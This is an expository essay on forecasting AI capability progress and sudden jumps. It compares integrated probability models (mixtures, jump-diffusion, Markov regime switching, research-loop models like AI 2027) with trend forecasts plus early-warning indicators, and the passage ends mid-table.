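# One model or two: forecasting ordinary AI progress and sudden jumps in AI capability

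## What is being forecast, and what the choice is

AI forecasting means predicting how capable AI systems will be at a given date, or when they will pass a given level of capability. Much of it relies on extrapolation, in which forecasters fit a line to a measure of capability that has risen steadily for some years and extend the line. This works well in an ordinary regime, a period when capability follows its recent trend with only the usual scatter. It is much less useful for tail events, which are outcomes that have very low probability under such a forecast. The tail event of most interest in AI is a sudden gain in capability.

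A forecaster can deal with sudden gains in two ways. One is to use an integrated model, a single probability model that covers both ordinary progress and sudden changes. The other is to keep a forecast that assumes ordinary progress continues, along with a separate system for detecting tail events. That system uses early-warning indicators, which are measured quantities meant to change before a sudden change or soon after it begins. There seems to be no published debate on exactly this choice for AI, so one often has to infer a forecaster's position from how they build their forecasts.

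### From test scores to a series

Either approach needs a series of numbers to forecast. The simplest candidate is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system gets right. But a score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can hide differences between systems at either end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. The first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second is much more capable. Two of OpenAI's recent reasoning models would both ace WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A score can also climb from one end of the range to the other within months.

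Scores also depend on the harness, the software through which a model takes the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A data series that mixed scores from the two harnesses would show a jump caused only by the change in software.

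METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something with no upper limit: the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take skilled people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI system about eight times on each, and fitted a curve:

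P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the system succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6 per doubling of task length, an invented but realistic value. The system would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

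The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not directly measure how long a system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system can do everything a person could do in two hours. A note by METR (2026) puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

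Forecasters plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, so on an ordinary axis the early models would all appear close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling makes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and already suspected that the pace had been faster since 2024.

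The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, takes another route and combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, as Ho and colleagues set it out, assumes that model m has a capability C and that benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness α, all on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because other models were tested on both and so link the benchmarks' difficulties. The units are arbitrary (the paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to zero, and the published index rescales the numbers). The fit uses no dates, but the capability of the best models still rises roughly in a straight line over time. It also tracks the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly closely, with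 an R² of 0.85, and one unit on the paper's scale corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. Linear growth in the index is therefore roughly equivalent to exponential growth in the horizon.

The drawback of a single number is that it averages over skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on a visual one. A sharp gain in one field could therefore raise the index only slightly.

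The measure itself also changes. METR warns on its own page that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and of earlier models' horizons by less. This flattens the fitted trend slightly, even though no AI system changed. The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment.

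Naam makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's series tracks only benchmark performance. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of the horizon could poorly predict what AI does in practice.

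### Three things people call a jump

People use "sudden jump" for at least three different events. A jump in the strict sense is a one-off rise in the level of capability above trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The third is the first appearance of an ability that no system had before.

The table uses an invented index that started at 100 in year 0 and gained 10 points a year, reaching 150 in year 5. It continues the index with no break, with a jump of 30 points just after year 5, and with a gain of 20 points a year from year 5 on. The last column gives the score on one hard test in the no-break case.

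| Year | Trend continues | Jump of 30 points | Rate doubles | Test score, trend unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | under 1% |
| 6 | 160 | 190 | 170 | 8% |
| 7 | 170 | 200 | 190 | 92% |
| 8 | 180 | 210 | 210 | over 99% |
| 9 | 190 | 220 | 230 | over 99% |
| 10 | 200 | 230 | 250 | over 99% |

In year 8, the jump and the slope change both put progress 30 points above trend, so someone who looked only at that year could not tell them apart. Their consequences are very different, because the jump puts progress three years ahead of the old schedule and keeps it there, while the doubled rate gains another year on that schedule every year.

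Zvi Mowshowitz addressed this ambiguity in November 2026 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which discusses a METR study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. He granted that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single step up at one model, Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. But he argued that this explanation fails once one includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models, and that the rate itself has risen.

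The test in the last column has a difficulty of 165 and a steepness of 0.5 on the index's scale, and the scores follow from the ECI formula. Its score rises from 8% to 92% in one year, although capability gained its usual 10 points. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes the same contrast in real data: a language model's prediction error may fall smoothly as computing power grows, while performance on particular tasks frequently moves unevenly. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra's result "a meaningful step change". He may have been right about capability, but the score alone isn't enough to tell, because steady progress through the steep part of the curve would look much the same, and the new ability could be dangerous in either case.

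For jumps in the strict sense there is a convenient unit, which comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies by a research group interested in whether AI would advance abruptly. It sizes a jump by the years of earlier progress that arrive at once:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and reaches 800 with a new development. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. In the invented series, the index gains 40 points between years 5 and 6. That is four years of progress in one, so the jump is three years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. A jump is robust if the group also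 judged it a clear departure from a well-formed trend.

Those thresholds suit bridges and ships better than they suit AI. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. That is a factor of more than 100,000, which would lengthen a one-hour horizon to more than 50 working years. A two-year jump would fall far below the ten-year threshold but still lengthen the horizon about elevenfold.

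The size of a jump also depends on which curve is treated as the trend. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, using the Royal Navy's largest ships as the comparison, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. A jump can also come with a change in the rate of progress. In 1987, a new superconductor raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and that rate went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

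### Capability and harm

A tail in capability means that systems turn out far more capable than the ordinary forecast allowed, while a tail in harm means improbably large damage. Either can occur without the other. A system far above trend might cause little harm because the laboratory that trained it does not release it, or because the gain comes in a field where little can go wrong. Great harm might occur without a jump in capability if thousands of organisations rely on one ordinary model that fails everywhere on the same day, or if steady progress carries systems over the threshold of a dangerous ability, as in the last column of the table.

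Systemic risk, the risk of harm that spreads through a whole system, concerns the tail of the distribution of harm. In the EU AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. A forecast of capability covers only the first. (Language models largely drafted the report's text under human direction.)

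Still, large jumps in capability and extreme harms are connected. AI Impacts thought that advanced AI would arguably be more likely to shift power, surprise people and be dangerous if it arrived in a large discontinuity. That is a reason to care about jumps, but anyone forecasting systemic risk also has to model how capability leads to harm.

### The choice as a formula

A regime is a stretch of time in which one rule, with one trend and one amount of scatter, describes the series. If a list of regimes covers every possibility and no two overlap, then for any outcome, whether a level of capability or an amount of harm:

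P(outcome) = sum over regimes of P(regime) × P(outcome given regime)

Suppose a forecaster in year 5 of the invented series wants to estimate the chance that the index will be 200 or more in year 8. For simplicity, the forecaster considers only the three paths in the table, ignores slowdowns, and assumes that yearly readings follow a bell curve around each path with a standard deviation of 10 points. On the unbroken trend, the expected value is 180 and the chance of reaching 200 is about 2%. On the jump and slope-change paths, the expected value is 210 and the chance is about 84%. If the forecaster gives the unbroken trend a probability of 85%, the jump 5% and the slope change 10%, the overall chance of reaching 200 is about 15%.

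An integrated model supplies every number in that sum, while an ordinary-regime forecast supplies only the 2%. That figure is sound as a conditional probability, but it is not the overall chance of the outcome. An early-warning indicator is evidence about the regime probabilities. If one moved and the forecaster cut the probability of the ordinary regime from 85% to 50%, the total would rise to about 43% with no change to the ordinary forecast. Calculating that total also requires an estimate of how likely the outcome is once the ordinary regime has ended, which the indicator does not provide.

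Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation is an example of a conditional term. They estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. They say the interval excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these account for most of their uncertainty.

Ho and colleagues go further by extending a straight line, which they call a naive forecast, and separately testing a method for detecting accelerations. This approach has the structure of separate models, but they don't argue for it over an integrated one, so it would be a stretch to call them advocates.

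### The 2020 research agenda

By 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had drawn up a research agenda that included both how to model AI progress and whether to focus on the capabilities of AI systems or on their impact. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then score them. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and 12 scored the resulting questions from 1 to 5. "How can we model AI progress?" scored 3.76 for importance, slightly below the average of 3.83, and 3.21 for feasibility. The question about capabilities or impact scored lower on both, at 3.42 and 2.69.

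Gruetzemacher and colleagues expanded the modelling question when they turned the results into research proposals, asking what other disciplines could teach about "modeling potential discontinuous progress". They suggested adapting Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random futures from a model, or building existing models of technological discontinuities into broader models of AI progress. Elsewhere in the agenda, their examples of questions that deserved in-depth analysis included which indicators or milestones to expect before discontinuous progress toward radically transformative AI. They worded both questions themselves, and the experts did not score either in that form.

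By then, AI Impacts had concluded in a footnote that if advanced AI was going to arrive in a large discontinuity, researchers should ask how to prepare for it or be warned of it, rather than when present trends would reach human level. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still calling for such warning, in the form of monitoring systems that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends".

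## The case for one model, and how such a model is built

The fullest statement of the case for an integrated model comes from banking. A bank forecasts its losses with a risk model of ordinary market movements, and it also runs stress tests to estimate what it would lose in a crash or some other rare event. Berkowitz (1999), then at the US Federal Reserve, objected in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* to running these tests outside the risk model. Because nobody had to say how likely the stress scenarios were, a bank was left with two forecasts and no clear way to combine them. He wanted banks to give each scenario a probability and put it into the risk model. A forecast of ordinary AI progress with a separate watch for jumps has much the same structure, and most of his argument carries over.

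### What one model offers

Anyone who has to act on a forecast needs one probability for each outcome. Suppose a safeguard costs 5% as much as the harm it would prevent, so it is worth buying if the chance of harm is above 5%. In the invented series from the introduction, the ordinary forecast gave a 2% chance of reaching 200 in year 8, while the sum over all the regimes gave 15%. If harm followed whenever the index reached 200, the safeguard would be worth buying at 15% but not at 2%.

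Scenarios without probabilities are even less useful. Berkowitz pointed out that a doomsday scenario might bankrupt a company and still be too unlikely to matter, and he had anecdotal evidence that some firms generally ignored their stress tests for this reason. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted about AI forecasting considered producing forecasts that can guide action to be among their highest priorities.

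Two unconnected models can also contradict each other. Suppose one team forecasts ordinary progress and finds the same 2% chance of reaching 200, while a second team forecasting tail events puts the chance of reaching 200 by any route at 1%. Both can be right only if the ordinary regime has at most a 50% chance of lasting, which perhaps neither team believes. The models can also miss some outcomes. If the first team excludes gains from new training methods and the second counts only jumps of 30 points or more, a new method that adds 15 points appears in neither forecast. An integrated model avoids both problems because its probabilities have to add up to one.

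Another argument for a single model is that a jump may change the trend that follows it, as the 1987 superconductor did. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A trend forecast made that month would have slightly underestimated the pace of progress, according to Ho and colleagues.

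The usual response to a break in a trend is to fit a new line. Writing about economic series in *Regime-Switching Models*, Hamilton (2005) argues that using one equation before a break and another after it may get the forecasts back on track, but it treats the break as something that anyone could have predicted with certainty from the start. Some imperfectly predictable force must have caused the change, so the two equations must be part of "some larger model encompassing them both". Similarly, a forecaster who has just raised the trend for AI from 8 points a year to 15 should also estimate the probability that it will change again.

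*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) divides capability into a base component and a reasoning component, each of which eventually levels off. By its estimate, the base component passed its inflection point just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning component will soon pass its own. Progress would then flatten unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. On this view, an ordinary trend is the progress produced by the last breakthrough, so nobody can forecast it far ahead without forecasting breakthroughs.

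The predicted plateau is doubtful. The fit uses few models, and its reported errors were measured on the same data it was fitted to. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since the first reasoning models as linear. But the point about breakthroughs doesn't depend on the date of a plateau.

Lastly, forecasters who use an integrated model are easier to hold to account. Standard backtests, which compare past forecasts with what happened, would apply to the whole forecast, including stress scenarios, and Berkowitz thought this a powerful argument for his approach. A forecaster who covers only the ordinary regime can explain any large miss by saying that the regime had ended. An integrated model includes a probability that the regime will end, so critics can score that too.

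### Mixtures of distributions

The simplest integrated model is a mixture, a weighted average of two or more probability distributions. With one stress scenario, Berkowitz's model is:

f(x) = (1 − p) × f_ordinary(x) + p × f_stress(x)

Here f(x) is the probability density, which gives the relative likelihood of each value x, and p is the probability of the stress scenario. To simulate the model, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1 − p, it draws an outcome from the ordinary distribution; otherwise, it draws one from the stress distribution. It repeats this many times and tabulates the results. Each extra scenario adds a term with its own probability, and the ordinary distribution gets the remaining probability.

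This basic form assumes that p is constant and that each period is a fresh draw, so a crash this year has no effect on the odds next year. Berkowitz suggested relaxing the assumption with a logistic function:

P(crash next period) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × m))

where m is the latest market movement relative to its average, a sets the usual crash probability and b sets how strongly recent movements affect it. In AI, an early-warning indicator could take the place of m. Berkowitz would also let risk managers change p by judgement, but he warned that no two models would then be the same, which would make them harder for outsiders to review.

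His case against separate forecasts seems too strong in one respect. He claimed that no weighted average of the basic and stress forecasts would in general be the best forecast, but running his own mixture through a single valuation model produces exactly such an average of the two loss distributions. The separate forecasts lack p, which someone could supply without rebuilding either of them.

### Trend, noise and randomly timed jumps

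The second family, jump-diffusion, comes from finance. The standard formula for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price) assumed that share prices move continuously, so that they can change only slightly in a short time. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, added jumps. He distinguished "normal" price changes, which come from a steady flow of minor news, from "abnormal" ones, which come from important news that arrives at separate moments. In a form suited to an index of AI capability, the model is:

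C(t) = C(0) + μt + σB(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

Here C(t) is capability after t years and μ is the yearly trend. B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement, and σ sets its size. N(t) is the number of jumps in those t years, and each J is the size of one jump.

The jumps follow a Poisson process. In a very short time h, the chance of one jump is about λh, where λ is the average number of jumps per year, and the chance of two is negligible. Over t years, the chance of exactly n jumps is:

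P(N(t) = n) = e^(−λt) × (λt)ⁿ / n!

Merton's jumps multiply the share price, which is the same as adding to its logarithm. Adding jumps suits the ECI because the index already behaves roughly like the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Merton also lowered the trend to offset the average effect of the jumps, so they added risk without changing the expected return. An AI forecaster who treats jumps as extra progress would leave out that adjustment.

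The model assumes that jumps arrive independently at a constant average rate, that their sizes are independent of one another, and that the jumps are unrelated to the ordinary noise. It also assumes that a jump raises the level permanently but doesn't change the trend. The assumption of an unchanged trend fits badly with the faster progress that came with reasoning models.

### Markov regime switching

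The third family allows the trend itself to change. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, introduced it to describe the business cycle, with one average growth rate for expansions and another for recessions. For AI, one could write:

gain in year t = μ(s) + σ(s) × ε

where s is the regime in year t, μ(s) and σ(s) are the average gain and the scatter in that regime, and ε is standard normal noise. The regime is hidden, so forecasters have to infer it from the gains.

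A Markov chain determines how the regimes follow one another. This is a random process in which, as Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, explain, the chance of entering each state depends only on the present state. A transition matrix lists these chances. Here is an invented one for an ordinary regime with an average gain of 15 points a year and a fast regime with an average gain of 25:

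| | Ordinary next year | Fast next year |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary this year** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Fast this year** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to one. An ordinary period lasts ten years on average (1 ÷ 0.1) and a fast one lasts five (1 ÷ 0.2).

Each new reading changes the regime probabilities. Suppose the forecaster is sure that this year is ordinary, so the matrix gives a 10% chance of the fast regime next year. The scatter in both regimes is three points, and next year's gain is 22 points. That gain is about nine times as likely in the fast regime as in the ordinary one, which raises the probability of the fast regime from 10% to about 51%. Applying the matrix again gives a 45% chance of the fast regime in the following year and an expected gain of 19.5 points. A forecaster could also include outside indicators in the same calculation.

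Regime switching can represent both a jump and a slope change. A single year in the fast regime leaves the index permanently about ten points above its old path, much as a jump would, while a long stay changes the slope for years. Similarly, Hamilton estimated that a typical recession in postwar America permanently lowered the level of gross national product by 3%, even though growth recovered afterward. If the chance of leaving the fast regime were zero, the slope change would also be permanent, but Hamilton thought that allowing a return was often more natural.

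*Forecasting turbulence in the Asian and European stock market using regime-switching models* (Engel, Wahl and Zagst, 2018) fitted a two-regime model to monthly returns on Japan's Nikkei 225 index from 1992 to 2015. In the calm regime, returns averaged 18.5% a year with a standard deviation of 12.9%. In the turbulent regime, they averaged −11.4% with a standard deviation of 22%. The regimes thus differ in volatility as well as average return, and the jump-diffusion model does not allow for such differences between jumps.

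This flexibility means there is more to estimate. Hamilton notes that a series often has few transitions between regimes, which makes it hard to estimate transition probabilities that depend on other variables. He adds that most applications therefore keep these probabilities constant and use only two or three regimes. Even testing whether a second regime exists is difficult, because if it doesn't, its parameters have no true values and the usual test is invalid.

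### An example in ECI points

Suppose that without jumps, the yearly gain in the ECI follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of 3. The mean matches Epoch AI's estimate for the period since April 2024, and the other numbers in this example are invented. Jumps happen 0.2 times a year on average, or once every five years. Their sizes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4, so an average jump brings eight months of ordinary progress at once.

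Over one year, this jump-diffusion is a mixture of distributions, one for each possible number of jumps. With no jumps, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 9. Each jump adds 10 to the mean and 16 to the variance.

| Jumps in the year | Probability | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Chance of gain above 25 | Chance of gain above 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 15 | 3 | 0.04% | almost 0 |
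| 1 | 16.4% | 25 | 5 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 35 | 6.4 | 94% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 45 or more | 7.5 or more | over 99% | 91% |

Multiplying each chance by the probability of its row and adding the results gives about a 10% chance of a gain above 25 and a 1.3% chance of one above 35. Without jumps, the chance of a gain above 25 would be 0.04%, so a forecaster who ignored jumps would understate the chance by a factor of more than 200.

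One could try to avoid modelling jumps by using a wider bell curve. The jump model has a mean of 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 17. Its variance is 9 + 0.2 × (10² + 4²) = 32.2, where the second term is the jump rate times the average squared jump. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of about 5.7.

| Gain above | Normal, no jumps | Jump model | Single normal, same mean and variance |
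|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 19% | 30% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 35 | almost 0 | 1.3% | 0.08% |

The wider curve is close to the jump model at 25 points, but at 35 its probability is about 17 times too low. It also makes moderately fast years too likely, with a 30% chance of a gain above 20 points, compared with 19% in the jump model. The chance of a gain below 10 points is 11%, compared with 4% in the jump model.

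Very different distributions can have the same variance, because variance measures only the average squared distance from the mean. In the jump model, most of the variance comes from jumps, which occur in only 18% of years. Years without a jump stay close to 15, while a few years land very far out. A single normal with the same variance has one symmetrical shape, so it spreads out every year a little and makes the extremes much too rare. Nearly two-thirds of the jump model's chance of exceeding 35 comes from years with exactly two jumps, which have no counterpart in the single normal.

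In *The Impact on Option Pricing of Specification Error*, Merton (1976) found the same pattern in option prices. He considered an investor who knows the true variance of a share's returns but wrongly believes that they contain no jumps. In one simulated case, jumps accounted for half the variance, and there was an average of half a jump before the option expired. The investor never overpriced an option by more than about 7%. But when the share was at half the price at which the option would start to pay, the correct value was about nine times the investor's estimate.

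Merton also found that the errors shrink over longer periods, because the sum of many gains increasingly resembles a bell curve. In the ECI example, a gain of 35 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For a five-year total that is also 3.2 standard deviations above its mean, the probability given by a single normal distribution is about 7 times too low, rather than 17 times. The smaller error helps long-range forecasts somewhat, but it is little help to a laboratory or regulator planning for next year.

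### When ordinary data dominate the fit

The example took the frequency and size of jumps as given. In practice a forecaster has to estimate them, and the main objection to integrated models is that a standard statistical fit can do this poorly. Such a fit chooses the parameters that make the whole record most probable. Since nearly all of the record is ordinary progress, the fit depends mainly on the centre of the distribution, and the tail then follows from the form the forecaster assumed. In the ECI example, a five-year record has a 37% chance of containing no jump. Someone who fitted a normal distribution to a record without jumps would probably conclude that gains above 25 hardly ever happen.

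*Joint modelling of the body and tail of bivariate data* (2022) warns that common models fitted to an entire data set give poor estimates of its extremes. In *Heavy-Tailed Density Estimation*, Tokdar, Jiang and Cunningham (2022) describe the sparse information in the tail as "getting washed away" by the bulk. A good overall fit is little evidence that the tail is right, because, as they point out, two distributions can be almost identical by a standard measure of overall distance while their tails shrink at completely different rates.

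A separate component for the tail does not always help. According to *A mixture model for unsupervised tail estimation* (2009), that component may end up describing most of the data, which improves the overall fit but makes the description of the tail worse.

A common solution is to fit a curve only to the observations above a high threshold. Tokdar and colleagues object that the threshold is hard to choose well, and that this method ignores what we can learn about the tail from the bulk of the data. They fit the bulk and the tail together using a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Their model starts with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, which determines how fast the far tail shrinks. A flexible correction then reshapes the rest, and the prior favours smooth corrections. In their simulations,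 this gave much better estimates of very high values than threshold methods did, even when the true tail departed from the Pareto form.

This answers the claim that a joint fit must get the tail wrong, but it is less reassuring about AI. The method relies on a smooth connection between the bulk and the tail, and a new training method might have no such connection with earlier progress. It was also designed for data sets of up to several thousand records, while the ECI frontier is a short series of record-setting models.

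Combining both parts in one model is still useful because values that aren't extreme can also be harmful. *Joint modelling of the body and tail of bivariate data* gives the example of air pollution, which can reach harmful concentrations within the body of the data. A model of extremes alone would miss those concentrations, just as it would miss steady AI progress that crosses a dangerous threshold.

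With so few jumps on record, defenders of integration also have to rely on expert judgement. Berkowitz accepted that someone would have to choose the probability of a crisis, but he thought they should be doing so anyway, and that it was better to state the number explicitly. Hamilton mentions priors as a way to handle more regimes than the data alone would support. The experts in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study leaned towards statistical methods but saw considerable benefit in supplementing them with judgement. Engel and colleagues' results suggest why data may not be enough. When they divided Europe's turbulent months into good and bad regimes, the good regime had an average return of 95% a year. They attributed this extreme value to the regime having only 21 months.

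This makes the integrated forecast's assumptions more explicit, but they may still be wrong. The 1.3% in the ECI example depends almost entirely on numbers that someone chose. Defenders therefore add sensitivity tests, which change one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Raising the standard deviation of jump sizes from 4 to 8 leaves the chance of a gain above 25 at about 10%, but more than doubles the chance of a gain above 35, to 2.9%. Halving the jump rate changes the chance of a gain above 35 to about 0.4%, and doubling the rate changes it to about 4%. A forecaster who reported only the chance of a gain above 25 would miss how sensitive the chance of a larger gain is to the assumptions. In a case like this, it makes sense to report the range.

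Another option is to fit the model by a different criterion. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives more weight to parameters that make the data more probable. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) describes an alternative, focused prediction, which gives more weight to parameters that better predict whatever the forecaster cares about, such as very high values. The method doesn't require the model to be correct, which is attractive when nobody knows the right form for the tail. But in the tests in *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), when the model was badly wrong, updates that focused on the upper tail gave poor predictions of the lower tail and poor accuracy overall. A forecaster with such a model would need one fit for ordinary progress and another for jumps, even if both used the same formula.

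## AI forecasting models that generate their own acceleration

Forecasters using the jump and switching models of the last section have to estimate how often progress speeds up, whereas a causal model is meant to explain why it does. Its equations describe how AI research produces better AI, which then contributes to the research. The same equations can produce slow or explosive progress, depending on how strong this feedback is.

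### The research loop

When AI systems take over some of the tasks in AI research, the same staff get more research done. Their research raises software efficiency, so training a system of a given capability takes less computing power. Developers can then train a more capable system with the same computing power, and that system can take over more of the research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has perhaps the most compact version of this loop. Software efficiency, S, grows according to a research production function:

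gain in S per year = R × S^(1 − β)

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

R is the amount of research, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 50% each of those tasks gets twice as many people, and at 90% it gets ten times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much it helps to add labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

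The share f depends in turn on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is the logistic function from the introduction, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation proceeds from there.

Dividing the first equation by S gives a growth rate of R ÷ S^β. If the amount of research stays constant, growth slows down because S keeps rising. This slowdown is normal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. For growth to speed up, the feedback must more than offset this slowdown. If research rises with software efficiency as S^e, the growth rate is proportional to S^(e − β), so growth speeds up when e is larger than β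 and slows down when e is smaller.

Suppose β is 0.5. If e is 0.6, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before, and if e is 0.4, each takes about 7% more. If e stayed at 0.6 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 15 years. That can't happen, so e would have to fall at some point.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up even when the human workforce and the supply of compute stay fixed. They stress that automating all of AI research would not guarantee it, although I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve, or some other input may run short.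 AI might lack the judgement to choose good experiments, or there might be too little compute to run them. Some improvements in algorithms also help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to exploit them.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still produce very fast progress if its inputs keep growing. In the METR model, e approaches α × v as automation nears 100%. That product is at most about 0.23 within the chosen parameter ranges, while β is at least 0.3, so the loop alone would fade. But compute in the simulations grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the human workforce doubles every year. The median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research during 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

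### The first models and AI 2027

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model already contained most of this. He used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do nearly everything people can. He then split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. With his settings, the model gave a date of around 2040 for an AI that could do nearly everything people can. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

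GATE, from Epoch AI, extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment pays for the compute to train and run more capable systems, those systems automate work, and the extra output funds more investment. With its median settings, GATE reaches the same milestone in 2034. It can produce an acceleration that a model of research alone would leave out, although building data centres and power plants takes longer than improving software.

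The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In one of the forecast's two versions, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success to the length they thought such a coder would need. They then moved the predicted date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. They gave a large probability (45% in Eli Lifland's case) to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

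A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that this curve largely fixes the answer in advance. With a first doubling of T months, and each later one shorter by a fraction a, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T ÷ a

The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months and 10%, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table starts from their 15-minute horizon and leaves out the speed-up from AI-assisted research.

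| Years from start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 3.5 | 160 hours | 14 million hours |
| 3.75 | 260 hours | infinite |

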